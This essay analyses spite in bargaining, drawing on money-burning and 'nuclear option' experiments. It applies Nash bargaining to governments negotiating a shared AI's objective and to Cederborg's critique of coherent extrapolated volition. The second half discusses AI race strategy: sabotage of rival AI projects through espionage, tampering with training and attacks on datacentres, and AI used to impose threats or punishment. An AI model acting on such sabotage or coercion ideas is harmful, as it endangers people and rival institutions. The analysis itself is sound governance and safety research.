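Many people will pay to make someone else poorer, but few seem to have a constant spite weight like party 1's in the siblings' example. Most appear to be reacting to an unfair advantage, a slight or harm they expect. When experimenters give one bargainer a costly way to ruin the other, the other makes concessions out of fear, but the bargainer with the threat ends up no richer on average.

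### Paying to burn other people's money

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four. Each group began with ten rounds of betting. The two players who came first in alphabetical order received 130 units of play money a round, plus a gift of 500 units, while the other two received 100 units a round. By the final stage, the favoured players had about £11 each on average and the others had about £6. Everyone then decided, once and anonymously, how much of each other player's money to "burn". Burning a unit cost the burner 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.25 units, depending on the session, and earned them nothing.

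Of the players, 62.5% burned something, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings.

A player with a constant spite weight should burn whenever the price is below that weight. Party 1, with a weight of 0.5, would burn at all four prices, while someone with a weight of 0.1 would stop before the price reached 0.25. The share of people who burned should therefore fall as the price rises, but it didn't. The average amount burned dropped clearly only at the highest price, from about 940 units to 525. If the constant-weight model were literally true, almost nobody would have a spite weight between 0.02 and 0.25, which is hard to believe.

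The choice of victims doesn't fit constant spite either. Players without the advantage burned undeserved money much more heavily than money won by betting, although a spiteful person would value destroying either equally. Favoured players showed the opposite pattern. Zizzo and Oswald suspect that these players expected others to burn their money and wanted to retaliate in advance, but the design can't clearly separate that motive from others.

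The payment rule could also have encouraged burning. Negative final balances were raised to zero, so a player who expected to lose everything could burn for free. More than a quarter of the burners had negative balances before this correction, but they had burned only slightly more than the other burners.

In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo removed the reason to retaliate pre-emptively. After everyone had decided whether to burn others' earnings, the experimenter picked one player at random and carried out only that player's decision, so a player whose burning took effect could not lose anything to the others. Almost half the players still burned, and they destroyed about 23% of the others' earnings. Expected retaliation therefore can't fully explain the burning. But about three quarters of the players showed a concern for rank, which again looks more like envy or a sense of fairness than spite.

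The *joy-of-destruction game* in Abbink and Sadrieh's *The pleasure of being nasty* (2009) has a simpler design. Two players each receive some money and simultaneously decide how much of the other's to destroy. In one version, chance also destroys some money, so victims usually can't tell how much of the damage their partner did. Players destroyed money in almost 40% of their decisions in that version. Destruction was rare when victims could see exactly what their partner had done, according to the working-paper version.

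Those pairs played repeatedly, so fear of revenge could explain why open destruction was rare. Abbink and Herrmann ruled that out in *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009) by having people play only once. Both players started with the same amount, and each could pay to reduce the other's. Significantly more of them did so when the money might disappear anyway. Abbink and Herrmann think nastiness feels less wrong when people can partly blame chance.

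Spite wins concessions in bargaining only if the other side knows about it, but people seem most willing to act on it when they can hide it.

### How far disagreement payoffs move the split

In the Nash solution for two selfish parties, raising one party's disagreement payoff by 10% of the pie raises its share by 5 percentage points. Anbarci and Feltovich tested this in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (2013). They drew disagreement payoffs at random, between 25 and 45% of the pie for a favoured player and between 5 and 25% for the other. Bolle and Otto report that an extra 10% for the favoured player raised that player's share by only 2.8 points, and an extra 10% for the other player lowered the favoured player's share by 2.9 points. Favoured players got about 57% of the pie on average, compared with 60% in the Nash solution.

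If the siblings behaved like these players, threats would be worth less than the theory implies. A selfish party 1 would gain only about 3.5 from committing to the second suit, instead of 6.

Bolle and Otto try to explain the gap with spite. They assume a spite weight between 0.7 and 1.2 for the weaker player and between 0.2 and 0.7 for the stronger one, the ranges they had used to describe an earlier experiment with alternating offers. More spite from the weaker player moves the split towards equality, and they calculate an average share of 53% for the stronger player, which is closer to equality than the observed 57%. Their arithmetic seems to contain a mistake, because their final equation gives a player only 95% of the pie when that player could have all of it without a deal. With the same ranges, their formula for the break-even share gives about 55.5%, which is closer to the data.

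Spite still can't explain why the split responds so weakly to both disagreement payoffs. In the Nash split for spiteful parties, an extra unit of d1 raises party 1's share by (1 − k)/2 and an extra unit of d2 lowers it by (1 + k)/2, where k, as before, measures how much more spiteful party 1 is than party 2. The sizes of these two effects add up to 1 whatever the spite weights are, so spite can weaken one effect only by strengthening the other. In Anbarci and Feltovich's data, they add up to about 0.57.

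Bolle and Otto call the fit of these responses "not satisfactory". Their assumption also implies, oddly, that a player with a disagreement payoff of 27 would get only 46% of the pie against a player with 23, because the slightly weaker player would be much more spiteful. They suggest that people in such close cases adopt a third set of preferences and split the pie about equally. Anbarci and Feltovich's explanation is aversion to inequality, which weakens both responses because it makes every split closer to equal.

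### Bargaining with a nuclear option

*Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option* (Heinicke, Mill and Orzen, 2024) combines bargaining with a threat to do further damage afterwards, which none of the experiments above does. Two players, A and B, had 60 seconds to divide 100 tokens by sending each other proposals, with no other communication. They could agree on any whole-number split except 50:50, which the researchers excluded so that people would have to bargain. If they failed to agree, each received a disagreement payoff that both knew in advance.

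The experiment had three treatments:

- Baseline: a failure to agree simply led to the disagreement payoffs.
- Nuke: after a failure, B could press a red button that cut A's payoff to 0 and B's own to 9.
- Threat: B had the same button but had to activate it first. B could do so during the talks, in which case A saw a flashing red frame, and could still decide later not to press it.

Each person played 11 rounds, with a different disagreement point each time. In one round, for instance, A and B would get 30 each if they failed to agree, and in another they would get 60 and 30. In five rounds, the disagreement payoffs added up to less than 100, so a deal created a surplus. In three they added up to exactly 100, and in the other three to more, so the players would have received more in total by not agreeing.

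The researchers recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Of the 5,559 people who started, most failed an attention or comprehension test or dropped out, and 742 reached the bargaining stage. They bargained within groups of about twelve, kept the same role throughout and changed partners between rounds. Player A didn't learn whether any B had pressed the button until the experiment ended, so no B could build a reputation by pressing it. Participants earned about $7 on average.

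#### Who should press the button

B's disagreement payoff was never below 30 tokens, which is more than B would get by pressing the button, so a selfish B's threat to press it is empty without a commitment. When the disagreement payoffs are 60 for A and 30 for B, pressing the button lowers A's payoff by 60 and B's by 21. In the Nash solution, a commitment to press it should therefore be worth (60 − 21)/2 = 19.5 tokens to a selfish B.

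Without a commitment, B would press the button at 60-30 only with a constant spite weight above 0.35 (the 21 tokens B would give up divided by the 60 A would lose). At 30-60, the weight would have to be above 1.7, because B would give up 51 tokens to destroy only 30. With party 1's weight of 0.5, B would press the button at 60-30 but at no other disagreement point in the experiment. If A knew this weight, B's share at 60-30 should rise from about 37 tokens to 70.

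Heinicke and colleagues use a different model of spite, in which a player's utility is

u = (own share of the total payoff)^θ × (own payoff)^(1 − θ)

A player with θ = 0 is selfish, and one with θ = 1 cares only about getting a large share, however small the total. Player B prefers the nuclear outcome if θ is above about 0.52 at 60-30 or about 0.82 at 30-60. The paper illustrates the model with θ = 0.3, which it describes as within the range of earlier estimates. At that value, no player B would ever prefer to press the button.

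The model also allows for impulsive mistakes. The odds of pressing the button equal the ratio of the nuclear outcome's utility to the ordinary outcome's utility, raised to the power λ, where λ measures how rational the player is. With θ = 0.3 and λ = 4, B would press it after about 11% of failures at 60-30 and after fewer than 1% at 30-60. With λ = 15, B would almost never press it. In this model, moderate spite makes destruction tempting enough that a player may choose it in a lapse of self-control.

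Spite doesn't always help a bargainer in this model or in the linear one. When the disagreement payoffs add up to more than 100, a deal makes the two players poorer in total. A spiteful player will then accept a worse deal than a selfish one would, because the other player also loses from it.

#### How often players pressed it

B used the nuclear button in fewer than 3% of all rounds, or about a tenth of the rounds in which talks failed. The rate was much the same in both treatments. Most B-players (85%) never used the button, and fewer than 3% used it more than twice. B-players used it more when A had a lot to lose and less when they themselves had a lot to lose, as both models of spite predict.

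The share of players who pressed the button at least once, 15%, is close to the 8 to 14% of people whom Fehr and Charness classify as envious or spiteful, but those who pressed it can't all have been spiteful. When Heinicke and colleagues asked B-players for their main reason for pressing it, 29% said retaliation, 26% curiosity and 22% anger. Only 12% said they had wanted to earn more than A. People may be reluctant to admit to spite, though all the respondents were anonymous.

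Players expected much more destruction than occurred. Before bargaining began, they estimated the chance that B would press the button if bargaining failed. Their estimates averaged about 17% in the Nuke treatment and 24% in the Threat treatment, where the button had to be activated first. Requiring activation made players think B was more likely to press the button, but it did not increase how often B pressed it.

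#### Whether having it paid

When the players reached a deal, B got better terms, by about 1 token on average in the Nuke treatment and almost 3 in the Threat treatment. At 60-30 the improvements were about 3 and 8 tokens. These gains are well below what commitment or known spite should bring, but roughly what A's fears would justify. If A thinks there is a 24% chance of losing everything, a disagreement payoff of 60 is worth only about 46 to A. Half of that 14-token drop, or about 7 tokens, should go to B.

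Although B got better deals, B's average payoff fell by 0.6 tokens from the Baseline in the Nuke treatment and rose by about 0.2 in the Threat treatment. Neither change was statistically significant. A's average payoff fell by 2.5 tokens in the Nuke treatment and by almost 4 in the Threat treatment. The next table gives the average change in payoffs at each disagreement point, including rounds without a deal. Its second column shows how spiteful B would have to be, with a constant spite weight, to want to press the button.

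| Disagreement point (A-B) | Spite weight needed | A, Nuke | A, Threat | B, Nuke | B, Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-30 | 0.35 | −7.4 | −9.8 | +1.8 | +6.7 |
| 60-40 | 0.52 | −4.1 | −7.4 | −0.6 | +2.9 |
| 40-30 | 0.53 | −1.5 | −3.7 | +0.5 | +1.7 |
| 60-50 | 0.68 | −6.3 | −8.5 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| 30-30 | 0.70 | −1.9 | −2.3 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| 50-50 | 0.82 | −1.5 | −3.5 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| 60-60 | 0.85 | −2.2 | −3.1 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
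| 50-60 | 1.02 | −2.8 | −3.6 | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| 30-40 | 1.03 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −3.2 |
| 40-60 | 1.28 | −1.3 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| 30-60 | 1.70 | +1.4 | −0.4 | −2.0 | −0.3 |

This table supports the theory better than the averages do. B's three largest gains in the Threat treatment came at the three points where the threat needed the least spite to be credible. Only two of B's gains, both in that treatment, were statistically significant, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

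B lost part of its gains from negotiation by pressing the button. B pressed it in almost 3% of rounds, at a cost of 21 to 51 tokens each time, which lowered B's average payoff by up to about 1 token.

Bad agreements also reduced the players' combined earnings. Players reached a deal in 62% of Baseline rounds, and the button raised this by 6 percentage points in the Nuke treatment and by 11 in the Threat treatment. The whole increase came from rounds in which a deal could add nothing to the total. Where a deal would create a surplus, agreement rates fell slightly, by 1 and 2 points. Where a deal made the pair poorer, they rose by 10 points in the Nuke treatment and 24 in the Threat treatment. For example, when the disagreement payoffs were 50 and 60, two players would have had 110 tokens between them if the talks failed and neither pressed the button. With the button available, both ended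 up about 3 tokens worse off.

Heinicke and colleagues also measure efficiency on a scale from 0%, if players always chose the worse of agreement and ordinary disagreement, to 100%, if they always chose the better. Efficiency was 84% in the Baseline, 57% in the Nuke treatment and 53% in the Threat treatment.

#### Bluffing with the button

In the Threat treatment, 57% of B-players activated the button at least once, but far fewer ever pressed it. Most activations were therefore bluffs or precautions, much as one would expect if selfish players can imitate spiteful ones at no cost.

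The bluffs seem to have worked, at least against stubborn opponents. Player B tended to activate the button after receiving poor offers, typically 39 seconds into the minute. A's offers then rose by about 8 tokens. Some of this rise would have happened anyway as time ran out, but at the same point in the minute, A offered more if B had already activated the button than if B activated it later in the round.

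#### What the experiment can say about spite

The researchers randomly assigned the button but couldn't randomly assign spite, so their main result shows what happens when an ordinary person holds a destructive option and the other side doesn't know how spiteful that person is. In the siblings' example, by contrast, Party 1 would certainly sue, and the other sibling knows it. To test that case fairly, the researchers would have had to tell A how B had behaved in earlier disputes, but their design kept A from finding out.

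The Baseline also repeats Anbarci and Feltovich's finding. An extra 10 in a player's own disagreement payoff raised that player's agreed share by about 3.4, and an extra 10 in the partner's lowered it by about 2.9. At 60-30, the stronger player got about 60 tokens, compared with 65 under the Nash solution for selfish players, so nearly the whole surplus went to the weaker player. If people resist unequal splits this much, even a fully believed threat will probably earn less than the theory implies.

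Heinicke and colleagues note that experienced negotiators might use such an option better. They also expect people to be more reluctant to use a real option that could change lives, although using it would do more damage.

### Why fair-minded people make weak threats

Most threats in bargaining are threats to refuse a deal. In *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) compare such threats with promises. A seller could invest 60 Swedish kronor, then about $8, to create a pie of 100. The buyer then proposed how to divide it. If the seller refused, both got nothing from the pie and the seller lost the 60. A fair split was 80:20 in the seller's favor, because it left each player with a net gain of 20. Each person played once, against a stranger in another room.

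In one treatment, the seller could send a written message with the investment. Of 33 sellers, 21 invested, and nine of those threatened to refuse anything below a stated share. Five of the buyers they threatened offered less anyway. Four of those five sellers accepted, including one who had demanded 80 and took 30, and the fifth refused. In another treatment, the buyer could send a message before the seller decided whether to invest. Ten investments followed an explicit promise, and the buyer kept the promise each time.

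The numbers are small, but they affected what the players earned. Sellers who invested lost about 13 kronor on average without messages, lost about 6 when they could send the message, and gained about 9 when the buyer could.

Ellingsen and Johannesson explain the difference with Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion and one addition, a cost l for going back on one's word. A buyer who dislikes being ahead gives up little by keeping a promise to share fairly, so even a small l is enough to hold the buyer to it. The seller is in a harder position. Refusing an offer of 50 leaves the seller 60 kronor behind the buyer, and so does accepting it, but accepting at least brings in 50 kronor. If α measures how much the seller dislikes being behind, the seller can credibly threaten to refuse any offer below

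(100α + l)/(1 + 2α)

up to the fair offer of 80. The first term is there without any threat. The second term is what the threat adds, and it shrinks as α grows. A cost of 40 for backing down adds 40 to a selfish seller's minimum, but only 13⅓ to that of a seller with α = 1. A fair-minded seller cares more about each extra krona when behind, so turning one down hurts more.

Fair-mindedness weakens the seller's position overall only when l is above 50, which is also when a selfish seller could hold out for more than half. When l is below 50, a larger α raises the lowest offer the seller will accept, because the first term grows faster than the second shrinks.

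For a seller with a constant spite weight s, the same calculation gives a minimum of (100s + l)/(1 + s). With no threat, a spiteful seller with s = 0.5 and an envious one with α = 1 both refuse anything below 33⅓, as in the ultimatum game. But if each has threatened to refuse and would lose l = 40 by backing down, the spiteful seller can hold out for 60 and the envious one for only about 47.

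## Negotiating the objectives of a shared AI

Suppose two governments plan to build one powerful AI together and must agree on its objective. They are its *principals*, the people, groups or states whose wishes it will serve. They divide influence over the objective much as the siblings divide an estate, and either can refuse a deal.

An AI that worked for only one principal would be worth 100 to that principal and nothing to the other. A compromise objective would be worth 80 to each, because some projects serve both. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives an example in which one group cares mostly about bliss and another mostly about wisdom, so they agree to create a society that has both. The two governments can also pay each other in money or territory, which lets them divide the total of 160 in any way they like. The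 Nash split is then

x1 = 80 + (d1 − d2)/2 + kD/2

Principal 2 is selfish, and principal 1 has a spite weight of only 0.1, so k is 0.1/1.1, or 1/11.

The AI can enforce the deal. A spiteful sibling could take the money and sue anyway, but principal 1 can't make a deal and then use the AI to harm principal 2 if the agreed objective forbids it. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make such contracts possible. Superintelligence could also make threats binding. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments, which would help both cooperation and coercion.

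### Four disagreement points

Four outcomes could serve as the disagreement point:

- No shared AI: nobody builds it, and life goes on as before.
- Rival AIs: each principal builds its own.
- Divided resources: each principal gets a fixed share of the chips, money and land, and uses it as it likes.
- A lottery: chance picks one principal, which then decides alone what the AI will do.

The first two can happen when talks fail. The other two are usually rules that somebody has to choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, face this choice in a different setting. They treat moral theories as bargainers to work out what a person who is unsure between the theories should do. Theories don't negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider "doing nothing", a lottery in which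 each theory's chance of deciding equals the person's confidence in it, and an "anti-utopia" point, which gives every theory its worst available outcome.

One of their examples shows how much can depend on this. Abdullah, who hands out charitable grants, is torn between a theory that counts the welfare of all animals and one that counts only humans. Three applications are worth (10, 10), (20, 0) and (15, 9) to the two theories. A fourth, which would inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals in search of a migraine cure, is worth (−50, 0), and neither theory favours it. With equal weights and the anti-utopia point as the disagreement point, the Nash solution picks the (15, 9) grant from the first three applications. Adding the rat experiment changes the choice to (10, 10), so the theory that counts all animals gets 10 instead of 15 merely because an option that harms rats is available.

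Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to look for the worst outcome only among efficient options, which excludes the rat experiment. That restriction helps less against spite, because a cruel option can be efficient if somebody wants the cruelty.

The table below compares the four disagreement points for principal 1, whose spite weight is 0.1. The payoffs and harms are illustrative. In every row, two selfish principals with no way to commit to threats would get 80 each.

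| If talks fail | Payoffs without deliberate harm | Principal 1's share if it can do no harm | Harm it would choose to do | Its share with that harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared AI | 20, 20 | 85.5 | None available | 85.5 |
| Rival AIs | 40, 40 | 83.6 | Sabotage that costs 2 and does 30 | 99.1 |
| Divided resources | 50, 50 | 82.7 | Spending 5 to do 60 | 113.2 |
| Lottery | 50, 50 on average | 82.7 | A loss of 200 at no cost, if it wins | 137.3 |

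If principal 1 can't harm principal 2, spite gains it the most when failed talks would leave them with no AI, because that outcome wastes the most. Even then, it gains only 5.5. The large differences come from what principal 1 could do to principal 2 after talks fail, and how much it would lose by doing it.

### Rival AIs and sabotage

Even states without spite may have reasons to sabotage each other's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the major powers are already in a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to gain control of the world through AI, its rivals face disaster whether it succeeds or loses control of the system, so they will try to disable the project. They could begin with espionage and covert tampering with training, move on to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and as a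 last resort bomb datacentres or threaten other targets.

Such a threat is credible even from a selfish state, because the state expects to do better by sabotaging the project than by letting it finish, so the cost of sabotage, c, is in effect negative. If both sides can stop each other, the disagreement point falls from (40, 40) towards (20, 20), the payoffs with no shared AI. Two selfish principals would still split the 160 equally, and a spite weight of 0.1 would gain principal 1 only about 2 more than before.

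Spite would matter more for the choice of targets. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use inspections to distinguish destabilising projects from datacentres that merely run consumer services. A state that fears only for its survival has no reason to attack the consumer services, but a spiteful state has one if it can do the damage with little loss to itself.

The standoff may not last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that it stays stable only while countries can see and sabotage each other's projects. Both conditions probably hold while the most advanced systems need many thousands of specialised chips, but that requirement could change. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner dominates the loser completely. The loser has no way to retaliate, so the race lacks the fear of retaliation that deters a first strike in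 a nuclear standoff.

A race like that is a lottery for total control with unknown odds. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two sides could go to war with both expecting to win. The same mistake can prevent a deal. If each principal believes it has a 90% chance of winning a prize of 100, each will refuse anything below 90. Together they want at least 180, but a shared AI would give them only 160, so they would fail to agree even if both were merely selfish.

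### Divided resources

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, model bargaining between moral theories with divided resources as the disagreement point. Each theory starts with a share of a person's resources equal to the person's confidence in it, and the theories then trade.

In one example, Jane is equally torn between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes all births. Giving all her money to a fertility programme would be worth 10 under the first theory and −10 under the second. A contraception programme would reverse these values, and malaria nets would be worth 3 under both. Without a bargain, half the money would go to each theory's favourite programme and the effects would cancel out, for a value of zero under both theories. The Nash solution is to spend all the money on malaria nets.

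The theories in this example harm each other only because their goals are opposed, not out of spite, and both gain when they stop. A spiteful principal also has a reason to do harm for its own sake, but when resources are divided, it has to use part of its own share to do so. With a spite weight of 0.1, principal 1 will do this only if each unit it uses makes principal 2 lose more than 10. Principal 2 could also use some of its own resources for defence.

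How well this protects principal 2 depends on how much damage technology allows per unit of resources. If one unit could do 100 units of damage, a spite weight just above 0.01 would be enough to make principal 1 spend it on harming principal 2.

### The lottery

The lottery removes even this protection, because the winner controls everything. Suppose the principals have equal chances of winning. If both are selfish, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0, so each can expect 50. A deal raises the total from 100 to 160, and they take 80 each.

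Now suppose that principal 1 has a spite weight of 0.1 and that, if it wins, it can have the AI impose a loss of 200 on principal 2 at no cost to itself. It would do so, because the harm is worth 0.1 × 200 = 20 to it. The payoffs are then (100, −200) if principal 1 wins and (0, 100) if principal 2 wins. On average, principal 1 still gets 50, but principal 2 gets (100 − 200)/2 = −50. The disagreement point has moved from (50, 50) to (50, −50), and the surplus has grown from 60 to 160. Principal 1's share is

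x1 = 80 + 100/2 + 160/22 ≈ 137

which leaves principal 2 with about 23. A mild dislike has taken 57 of the 80 that principal 2 would have had.

Only 2.7 of these 57 units come from principal 1's higher break-even share in a lottery without harm, and the rest come from the threat. In the siblings' dispute, the threat of a second suit was credible only if party 1's spite weight was above 0.4. When principal 1 loses nothing by imposing harm, any spite weight above zero makes the threat credible. Even if principal 1 had to lose 19 to impose the loss of 200, it would still do so, and its share would be about 133.

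Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to expect harm to take so few resources, which is that the same resources may produce far more of what a person hates than of what that person wants. In one of their examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can extract resources from him by threatening to mistreat large numbers of them. They warn that if bad outcomes weigh more than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people who never make threats could, like principal 2 here, lose most of their resources to those who do.

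A selfish principal 1 that could bind its AI in advance to impose the loss would get 130, only 7 less than a spiteful one would. Mild spite therefore matters most when commitments are hard to make. If principal 2 could also bind itself to do the same harm, the disagreement point would be (−50, −50), and even a spiteful principal 1 would get only about 92. But failing to agree would then be catastrophic whoever won.

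A principal could offer the opposite commitment. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a state with powerful AI could reassure its rivals, includes the idea of writing respect for the rivals' sovereignty into the document that sets out how an AI should behave. Under the lottery, principal 1 would lose about 55 by making such a promise before the talks, so it would do so only as part of a deal.

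Principal 2's share keeps shrinking as the harm grows. If principal 1 could impose a loss of about 283 instead of 200, principal 2 would agree to give up everything.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for an AI that serves everyone is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes an AI that would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments, and had more self-knowledge and self-control. Suppose a friend asks for orange juice and there is only lemonade. If you bring the lemonade because your friend would want it if they knew this, you have extrapolated their wishes.

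The word "coherent" limits the AI to wishes that most people would still share after this process. Nearly everyone would presumably want the AI not to kill them, so it wouldn't. It would leave pizza toppings alone because people might never agree on them. Yudkowsky does not recommend CEV for the first powerful AI, because it is too hard to get right. He sees it as something people could agree on in advance. Two people who disagree about what is right might both accept a procedure for finding out, just as scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree on how to measure it.

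People may still disagree after thinking everything over, and a majority vote would let 51% ignore everyone else. Arbital therefore borrows the idea of a parliament, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for settling conflicts between moral theories. Members can use most of their limited influence on the decisions they care about most. For example, a small group that strongly opposed cruelty to animals could prevent it, since few others would want it much.

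In the negotiated version of CEV, every person has a delegate who knows what that person would want on reflection. The delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery would settle the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Nobody holds the lottery, but it serves as the disagreement point. A majority therefore has to offer something to a minority, which could otherwise vote for its own favourite outcome and have some chance of getting it.

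### Cederborg's argument

Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, pointed out that this lottery rewards people who want to hurt others. He imagines a small number of fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI could devise. They hold this as a sincere moral belief, not as a negotiating tactic. The argument goes as follows:

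1. If there is no deal, the fanatics' delegates vote for the maximum punishment, and all the delegates have to treat this as having a small chance of happening.
2. The fanatics would give up this small chance in exchange for the near certainty of a lesser punishment.
3. The heretics' delegates fear the maximum punishment so much that they prefer the lesser one for certain to even a small chance of the other.
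4. Nearly everyone therefore votes for the lesser punishment.

The lesser punishment can be horrific, as long as the AI could think of something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates vast numbers of new minds that each heretic would care about and then tortures those minds.

This outcome is worse than anything in the lottery between the two governments, where the spiteful side took a larger payment and nobody was deliberately harmed. The outcomes differ because principal 1 can use resources, whereas fanatics who have no use for them will accept only punishment. Each unit that principal 2 pays to principal 1 raises principal 1's utility by 1.1, while destroying a unit of principal 2's payoff raises it by only 0.1, so principal 1 prefers the payment.

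Most spiteful people would probably be more like principal 1. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg describes Bill, who thinks that every other human deserves to suffer. The others have to give Bill something in return for not voting to make them suffer, and the worse the harm he wants, the more they have to give him. A person who could choose what to want before the AI examined everyone's wishes would therefore benefit from choosing to hate the others.

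The hypothetical lottery also gives each spiteful person a chance of becoming a dictator with a superintelligence, a chance they would not have in most real disputes. If talks between billions of people broke down, a few fanatics could do only limited damage, and others could try to stop them.

### How much power would spite bring?

In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the criticism as more than enough reason not to use the lottery as a starting point for negotiation. In his example, 1% of people are trolls who truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. A lottery then gives the other 99% a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance of hell, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. Yudkowsky concluded that the trolls could demand control of all resources in exchange for doing no harm.

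That is the worst deal the others would accept, but the Nash solution doesn't necessarily give the trolls so much. Suppose a fraction q of the population are trolls. Whichever group wins the lottery gets 100, and if the trolls win, the others get −100r, where r is the size of the harm relative to the benefit. The disagreement payoffs are d1 = 100q for the trolls and d2 = 100(1 − q) − 100qr for everyone else. With 100 to divide, the surplus is 100qr, and all of it comes from avoiding the harm.

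When the groups differ in size, a weighted version of the Nash solution raises each group's gain to the power of its share of the population before multiplying. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the same rule for moral theories, with a person's confidence in each theory as the weight. They note that splitting a theory into identical copies with the same combined weight changes nothing, and the same is true of people who want exactly the same outcome. The trolls get their break-even share plus a fraction q of what remains between the two sides' break-even shares. This works out as

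x1 = 100q + 100qr(s1 + q)/(1 + s1)

If trolls make up 1% of the population, their share of the 100 is:

| Trolls' spite weight | Harm 100 times as bad as the benefit is good | Harm only as bad as the benefit is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 51.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 92 | 1.9 |

Without any threat of harm, the trolls would get 1. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore holds for trolls who care about little except hurting others. Less spiteful trolls get less, but a spite weight of 0.1 still gives them eleven times their share of the population. Their small voting weight hardly limits them, because most of their gain comes from their break-even share, which the weighting doesn't reduce.

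The comparison between the last two columns is relevant to several replies to Cederborg's post. One reader argued that true fanatics are rare and would have few votes, and suggested that minds designed for welfare, unlike evolved ones, might be capable of about as much happiness as suffering. The second point is much stronger. Even very hateful trolls get less than twice their proportionate share if r is 1, but rarity alone doesn't protect anyone if r is 100.

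Another reader compared the argument to "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss determines what a person does. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone, the lesser punishment might be almost as bad as the maximum one, and the threat would achieve little. Cederborg replied that the term doesn't fit a chance of one in a hundred or one in a thousand. He also expects a clever AI that could do anything to find something far worse than a punishment limited to what the victim can understand.

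The objection is stronger for a single fanatic. The trolls' gain depends on the product of q and r, so one person among eight billion could match the effect of Yudkowsky's 1% on the disagreement point only with harm about eight billion times as bad as the benefit is good. Cederborg's example, which involves enormous numbers of tortured minds, reaches that scale only if people's considered wishes weigh suffering in proportion to its amount, which is doubtful for most people.

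The hatred might also disappear on reflection. In an example on Arbital, someone wants revenge on a rival family but might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation. One of Cederborg's critics guesses that nobody would still want eternal torture after such a process. Cederborg answers that the procedure gives the largest bonus to whoever is still most determined to hurt others, whatever population it starts from. Both could be right, since reflection might remove the fanatics but leave some people with a spite weight of 0.1. Nobody has measured how spiteful people would be after reflection.

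A further reply is that powerful states would never accept such a procedure, because a deal has to offer them more than they could get by force. Cederborg agrees that this version of CEV is probably no longer an option. He worries more that people failed for years to notice that the lottery rewards hatred, and that another proposal with a similar flaw could be accepted.

### What changes with many principals

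Removing the lottery creates a different danger when there are many principals. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg considers an AI that always picks an option that would beat every other in a one-to-one vote. If 51% of people agree about everything and would slightly prefer the other 49% to suffer, the AI makes the 49% suffer as much as possible. In ordinary politics, such a majority probably wouldn't bother, because it would risk a civil war. The AI removes that risk, so a very small spite weight is enough to produce this outcome. With a lottery, the same majority would back down at once, because the minority could win.

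Another suggestion is to keep the lottery but let delegates vote only for options that make nobody worse off. Cederborg argues that this would leave no options, because among billions of people, any action will make things worse for someone, and so will doing nothing. For example, a person who thinks it wrong to leave heretics unpunished would count mercy as a loss. He concludes that people need influence over how the AI treats wishes that concern them, which leads to proposals to exclude spiteful wishes from the count.

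Numbers also make mutual spite more destructive. Two principals can find a deal if the product of their spite weights is below 1, so a weight of 0.5 on both sides leaves room for one. Suppose instead that n principals each put a weight of s on every other principal's payoff. If a deal gives principal i a gain of g_i and all of them together a gain of G, principal i prefers it to disagreement only if

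g_i > s(G − g_i)

Adding up this condition for all n principals gives G > s(n − 1)G, so a deal that creates a total gain is possible only if s is below 1/(n − 1). A weight of 0.5 rules out every such deal among three principals, and a weight of 0.1 does so among eleven, because at least one principal's displeasure at the ten others' gains would equal or exceed its own gain. At higher weights, all the principals would prefer an equal loss for everyone to no deal.

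This calculation assumes that each principal resents every other one equally. Spite against only some principals can divide the victims. In a variant that Cederborg offered in reply to his critics, half the heretics are willing to convert. The fanatics agree to spare this half if its delegates vote to punish the other half. The delegates accept because they have no other way to make sure that the AI never targets the willing heretics.

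A larger group of principals is also more likely to include a spiteful one. If each has an independent 1% chance of being spiteful, a group of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one. How much a spiteful principal gains depends on whether the others need its consent. If 99 governments can build the AI without the spiteful hundredth, and it can't do them much harm, they don't have to make concessions to it. A lottery that includes every government prevents the others from leaving it out.

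## Leaving spiteful preferences out of the count

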